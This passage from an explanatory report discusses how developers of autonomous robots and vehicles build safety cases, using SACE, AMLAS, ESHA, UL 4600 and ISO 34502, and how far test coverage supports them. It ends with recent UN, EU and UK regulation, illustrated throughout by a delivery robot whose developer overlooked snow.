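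| The robot copes with unlisted situations | Trials with objects chosen by outsiders; tests in which conditions leave the ODD | Somebody thought of every surprise in the trials; stopping may itself be dangerous |

Good results can still leave considerable doubt about the simulator. Even if 30 randomly chosen runs on the track all agree with it, there could still be a mismatch in up to 10% of situations under the 3/n rule.

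Suppose the developer never thought of snow. The ESHA worksheet lists tarmac, gravel and grass under "terrain surfaces", so the category looks complete. The grid has no level for snow, so coverage can still reach 100%. The track tests take place in July, and their results match the simulator's. The sub-claims about hazards, tests and the simulator all look well supported, but the same omission undermines them. The weather records could expose it because they did not come from the developer's list. An outsider who chose snow for the trials could also expose it. A reviewer should check where each piece of evidence came from as well as what it shows.

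Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the top claim needs all five sub-claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. Limiting that chance to 5% or less, however the sub-claims depend on each other, would require 99% confidence in each. These percentages would be judgements, since nobody can measure the probability that a hazard search was thorough. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists weak treatment of uncertainty among the criticisms of safety cases.

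Developers can also word a claim too strongly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the claim that hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, and supports it with continuing review by appropriate people during design and at fixed points in deployment. A review can find an omission but can't show that none remain. The courier's developer could more easily defend the claim that the search was systematic and is still going on.

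### SACE for the whole system

SACE has eight stages, which run alongside ordinary safety engineering. A discovery in one stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. The guidance covers work before deployment and leaves monitoring in service to other documents. The environment enters at every stage:

| Stage | What the developer does | How the environment enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the robot does by itself, its operational domain and its operating scenarios | The domain model includes things outside the robot's mission |
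| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyses each decision the robot makes | Each decision meets several possible states of the world |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Sets safety requirements for the whole robot | The permitted domain may shrink after a failure |
| 4. Safety requirements | Passes the requirements down to subsystems and components | Assumptions about the surroundings, such as road grip, have to survive the translation |
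| 5. Design | Chooses the architecture | Different kinds of sensor protect against unexpected conditions |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design could introduce | Chosen parts may work badly in some conditions, such as low sun |
| 7. Operation out of context | Plans for leaving the domain | The robot has to recognise the boundary |
| 8. Verification | Tests the robot or proves properties of it | Tests have to cover the domain and the scenarios |

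In stage 2, analysts break each scenario into steps and find the points where the robot must make a decision. For each decision, they compare the true state of the world with what the robot believes. For example, an object may or may not be in the robot's path, the robot may be right or wrong about it, and the robot can continue, slow down, go round or stop, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. Some are impossible, such as going round an object the robot has not detected. Others are dangerous even though the path is clear. A car that wrongly believes a cyclist is on a roundabout may stop without warning, and the driver behind may hit it.

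The same analysis works for the courier's decision to escape across the grass. The grass is bare or snowy, the robot believes it is one or the other, and the robot either brakes in its lane or steers off the road. The analyst can easily find the dangerous case among these eight combinations, but only if "snowy" is listed as a possible state. With the ice-cream van, the robot correctly believes an object is present but is wrong about what it is. A yes-or-no question about presence can't represent that mistake, so the analyst would need another value, such as "present but misidentified".

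Stage 3 requires a definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues leave to others. They report that the UK's Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Stage 3 also lets a developer define a smaller domain for a damaged system. For example, a shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed.

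The design stage deals with conditions that nobody predicted. Extra components help only if they differ from the existing ones, since identical components share the same weaknesses. A second camera of the same type would have the same trouble with a featureless snowy verge, but a different kind of sensor might not. Stage 6 then repeats the search for hazards for the chosen components. Hawkins and colleagues add the guide word "erroneous but credible" to HAZOP to cover errors such as a confident reading of snow as dry ground.

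Stage 7 advises leaving a margin inside the boundary of the robot's domain, because sensors are noisy and slow. If the courier's rain gauge can be wrong by 0.5 mm/h, the developer should set the working limit at 2.0 mm/h instead of 2.5. To avoid repeatedly stopping and starting when the rain hovers around 2.0, the robot might wait for ten dry minutes before it resumes. Handing control to a person doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car after taking over. At 50 km/h, the car would travel nearly 500 metres in that time.

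Situation coverage enters the safety case mainly in stage 8, which Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026. The developer has to justify that the tests cover the safety requirements, the features of the domain and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and rare but dangerous edge cases. The guidance sets no required coverage percentage. Hawkins and colleagues call justifying the level of coverage a major challenge, and note that autonomous systems have no accepted testing standards for measuring it. Developers may also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the robot always has some property. A proof covers every case in the model, so coverage then depends on whether the model represents the robot and its surroundings. For example, a proof that the courier always stops in time would hold only for the surfaces in the model.

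### AMLAS for learned components

The courier's pedestrian detector needs its own argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment.

In the scoping stage, the developer decides which of the whole robot's safety requirements the detector has to meet, given the detector's role and surroundings. The argument explicitly assumes that these requirements are correct, because the robot's main safety case is supposed to show that. If the main case omits snow, the detector's case can therefore omit it too without containing any error of its own. AMLAS has feedback loops for revising the requirements, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem.

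In the requirements stage, engineers translate a requirement about the world into one about the model's output. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that the box the detector draws around a person is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. Another example is that the detector must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. This average can hide a dangerous pattern. If the remaining 7% are scattered frames, the detector may find each person in the next frame, but if they are all people in dark coats at dusk, the robot may never detect them. AMLAS therefore also requires engineers to set robustness requirements, such as that the detector must work throughout the range of lighting the robot will meet.

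The list of situations affects a learned component most directly in data management, where the developer has to write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. A relevance requirement excludes images from the wrong viewpoint, such as aerial views of a road. One example of a completeness requirement is that the data include samples from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on rural roads and under urban street lighting. The courier's developer could use its situation space to specify how many images it needs of each surface in each kind of light. If the list of surfaces included snow, this would expose the lack of snow in images collected between April and October.

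Accuracy concerns the labels that people attach to the data. AMLAS cites a study of eye images in which errors fell by 30% when specialists settled the labels together instead of by majority vote. The training data for a model that detects kidney failure was poorly balanced because 93.6% of it came from men, so the model's results may be worse for women.

The developer then produces three datasets. It trains the model on one, checks it during development on another, and keeps the last for verification. Separate datasets can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but not a gap that all three share. In the deployment stage, engineers install the model in the robot and test the two together, which could also reveal the gap if the tests take place in winter.

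A full AMLAS case takes a lot of work for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a system that brakes for pedestrians, and the process produces 34 pieces of documented evidence. The system is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator with a deliberately small ODD, so the paper shows that engineers can follow the process but doesn't show that the system would be safe on a road.

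### Industry standards and Waymo's approach

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. Koopman was a leading contributor to it. The standard contains long lists of topics for a developer to address, including unusual road users, damaged infrastructure and maintenance mistakes. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular tests. The developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, have the case independently assessed, and track measurements in service that could show a claim is false. For the courier, this might be how often it brakes late on a wet road. The lists make common omissions less likely, but like any list, they can't include what their writers didn't think of.

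ISO 34502 (2022) is narrower and gives guidance on scenario-based evaluation of automated driving on limited-access highways. Engineers look for scenarios that are dangerous because of what the vehicle perceives, what other traffic does, or how well the vehicle can control its movement. For the courier, examples are low sun, a car cutting in, and snow under the wheels. These three categories are a useful way to divide the search, although the standard does not cover the courier's suburban streets.

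*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. A blocked sensor is an architectural hazard, passing a stopped school bus is a behavioural one, and the backlog of requests to remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut is an operational one. The paper explains the method but doesn't include the full case and its evidence, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether Waymo's list of situations was adequate.

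### A number or a reasonable effort

A developer can argue that the robot's risk is below a stated number. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a vehicle meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. Developers therefore usually divide the target among the hazards they know about and show that each one stays within its share.

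This calculation is very sensitive to missing hazards. Suppose the developer lists 100 hazards, limits each to one death per billion hours, and meets every limit exactly. The total is one death per ten million hours, which is the target. If the list omits ten hazards that each cause three deaths per hundred million hours, the true total is four times the target, and the calculation would not show this. Harper and Caleb-Solly make the general point that targets derived from an incomplete set of hazards will be wrong. A developer could reserve part of the target for unlisted situations, but would then have to estimate their risk, and that estimate is weak until a large fleet has been in service.

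Harper and Caleb-Solly prefer an argument that the developer has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and designed ESHA to support it. The phrase comes from UK law, including the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Under a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine, the person responsible must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The developer would have to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, that no better practicable means existed, or that the cause of harm was outside the scope of its undertaking.

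An omission defeats this argument only if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified the hazard. A developer in a town that gets snow every winter would have little defence for omitting snow. The ice-cream van is a harder case, because an engineer might foresee that the robot could misidentify a large object without thinking of that particular one. Completed ESHA worksheets would help the developer show that it had considered every category of object, but they would not excuse it for missing an obvious example.

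According to Harper and Caleb-Solly, the evidence also has to be objective, so the developer can't rely on the experience or good conduct of its analysts. This standard is difficult for ESHA to meet because people fill in its categories from memory and experience, even though the categories themselves are formal and independent of the analysts. Harper and Caleb-Solly also say that the safety case should demonstrate exhaustive coverage of potential hazards. With ESHA, the developer can claim exhaustive coverage only for the categories, which is less than a court or an injured person might expect.

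The developer also needs numbers for this argument, because it compares costs with benefits. Suppose winter tyres for 500 couriers cost £200,000 a year and would prevent 0.02 deaths a year. If the developer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000 a year, a fifth of the cost. The developer might argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate, though the law sets no fixed ratio. If snow is three times as common as the developer thought, the benefit is £120,000, the ratio of cost to benefit falls from 5 to 1.7, and the argument against the tyres is much weaker. Leaving out a situation also makes a measure look less worthwhile, because the developer doesn't count the harm it would prevent in that situation.

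A numerical argument can be wrong even when everyone has been careful. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that an argument from reasonable practicability can be sound even if the robot is still too dangerous to use, and they leave it to politicians to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the two arguments. Its guidance treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an activity should normally impose on a member of the public, and expects the people responsible to reduce the risk further where practicable. The courier's developer could likewise set a numerical limit for the risk it can estimate and record how it searched for the risk it cannot estimate.

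### Does high coverage invite false confidence?

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems, which critics cited in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* call confirmation bias. Situation coverage is especially open to this bias because the percentage can only rise as testers add tests to a fixed grid, and a manager who doesn't know how the developer chose the cells may mistake "98% covered" for "98% safe". Experiments with seeded faults have not clearly shown that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

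Supporters reply that coverage is one piece of evidence among several, as code coverage is in aviation. Aircraft software engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests executed. If some code did not run, they find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose. The engineers do not treat the measurement as proof that the software is safe.

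The courier's developer could use situation coverage in the same way. It would write tests from the hazards and safety requirements, measure coverage afterwards, and explain every empty cell. For example, if no test included a cyclist at an unlit roundabout, the town might have no unlit roundabouts, or somebody might have forgotten to test that situation.

However, the comparison with aviation is limited because the robot's developer chooses the cells and can merge them, while an aircraft software team can't remove untested code from its coverage results by describing it more broadly. Several strands also provide less protection when they share a source, as with the missing snow.

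A reviewer could deal with both problems by asking someone outside the company to write a second grid without seeing the first. If the tests cover 95% of the developer's cells but only 60% of the outsider's, the outsider's untested cells are situations to investigate. If the tests cover both grids about equally well, the developer has better grounds for confidence, though both people may have forgotten the same things.

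### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted international rules for automated driving in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale under a 1958 agreement. A parallel global technical regulation is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that the EU, the UK, the United States, China and eight others voted for the global technical regulation, and three abstained.

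The vote did not immediately change what developers have to do. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Members of the 1998 agreement also have to go through their own national processes, and may notify the UN that they can't adopt the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

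The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says they apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within a defined ODD, including those that sometimes require the driver to take over. According to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation did not set a single numerical test for this. Regulators will rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

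Regulation may also make coverage a legal requirement. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes Regulation 185 as the first to require manufacturers to prove that they have covered the ODD, using a documented method, metrics and targets. It adds that miles driven do not count as evidence. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. Even on that reading, manufacturers would have to justify their choice of cells.

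Much will depend on how regulators interpret the ADS regulations. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers ODDs, safety cases and how to show that a simulation is credible. One unresolved question is whether "other road user" should include animals. The draft regulation already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a wider definition would require vehicles to respond to insects. ESHA has a category for animals, so its analysts must also decide which ones matter.

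Regulation 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A courier that drives on the road could fall into one of these categories, but a small robot that stays on the pavement probably would not.

The EU already has its own rules in Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must define the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave the ODD. The manufacturer must also consider the traffic scenarios listed in an annex and add others where its ODD requires them. The approval authority assesses the safety concept, audits the company's safety management, carries out tests and checks that any simulation is credible. These documents serve much of the same purpose as a safety case. As adopted in 2022, the regulation allowed approval only of vehicles made in small numbers, but in 2025 the European Commission announced plans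 to relax this limit, beginning with automated parking. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, UN regulations can enter the EU system as requirements or as alternatives to EU law.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its developer intends, which is close to requiring an ODD. The government must publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. The Act leaves details such as test scenarios and the form of a safety case to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.
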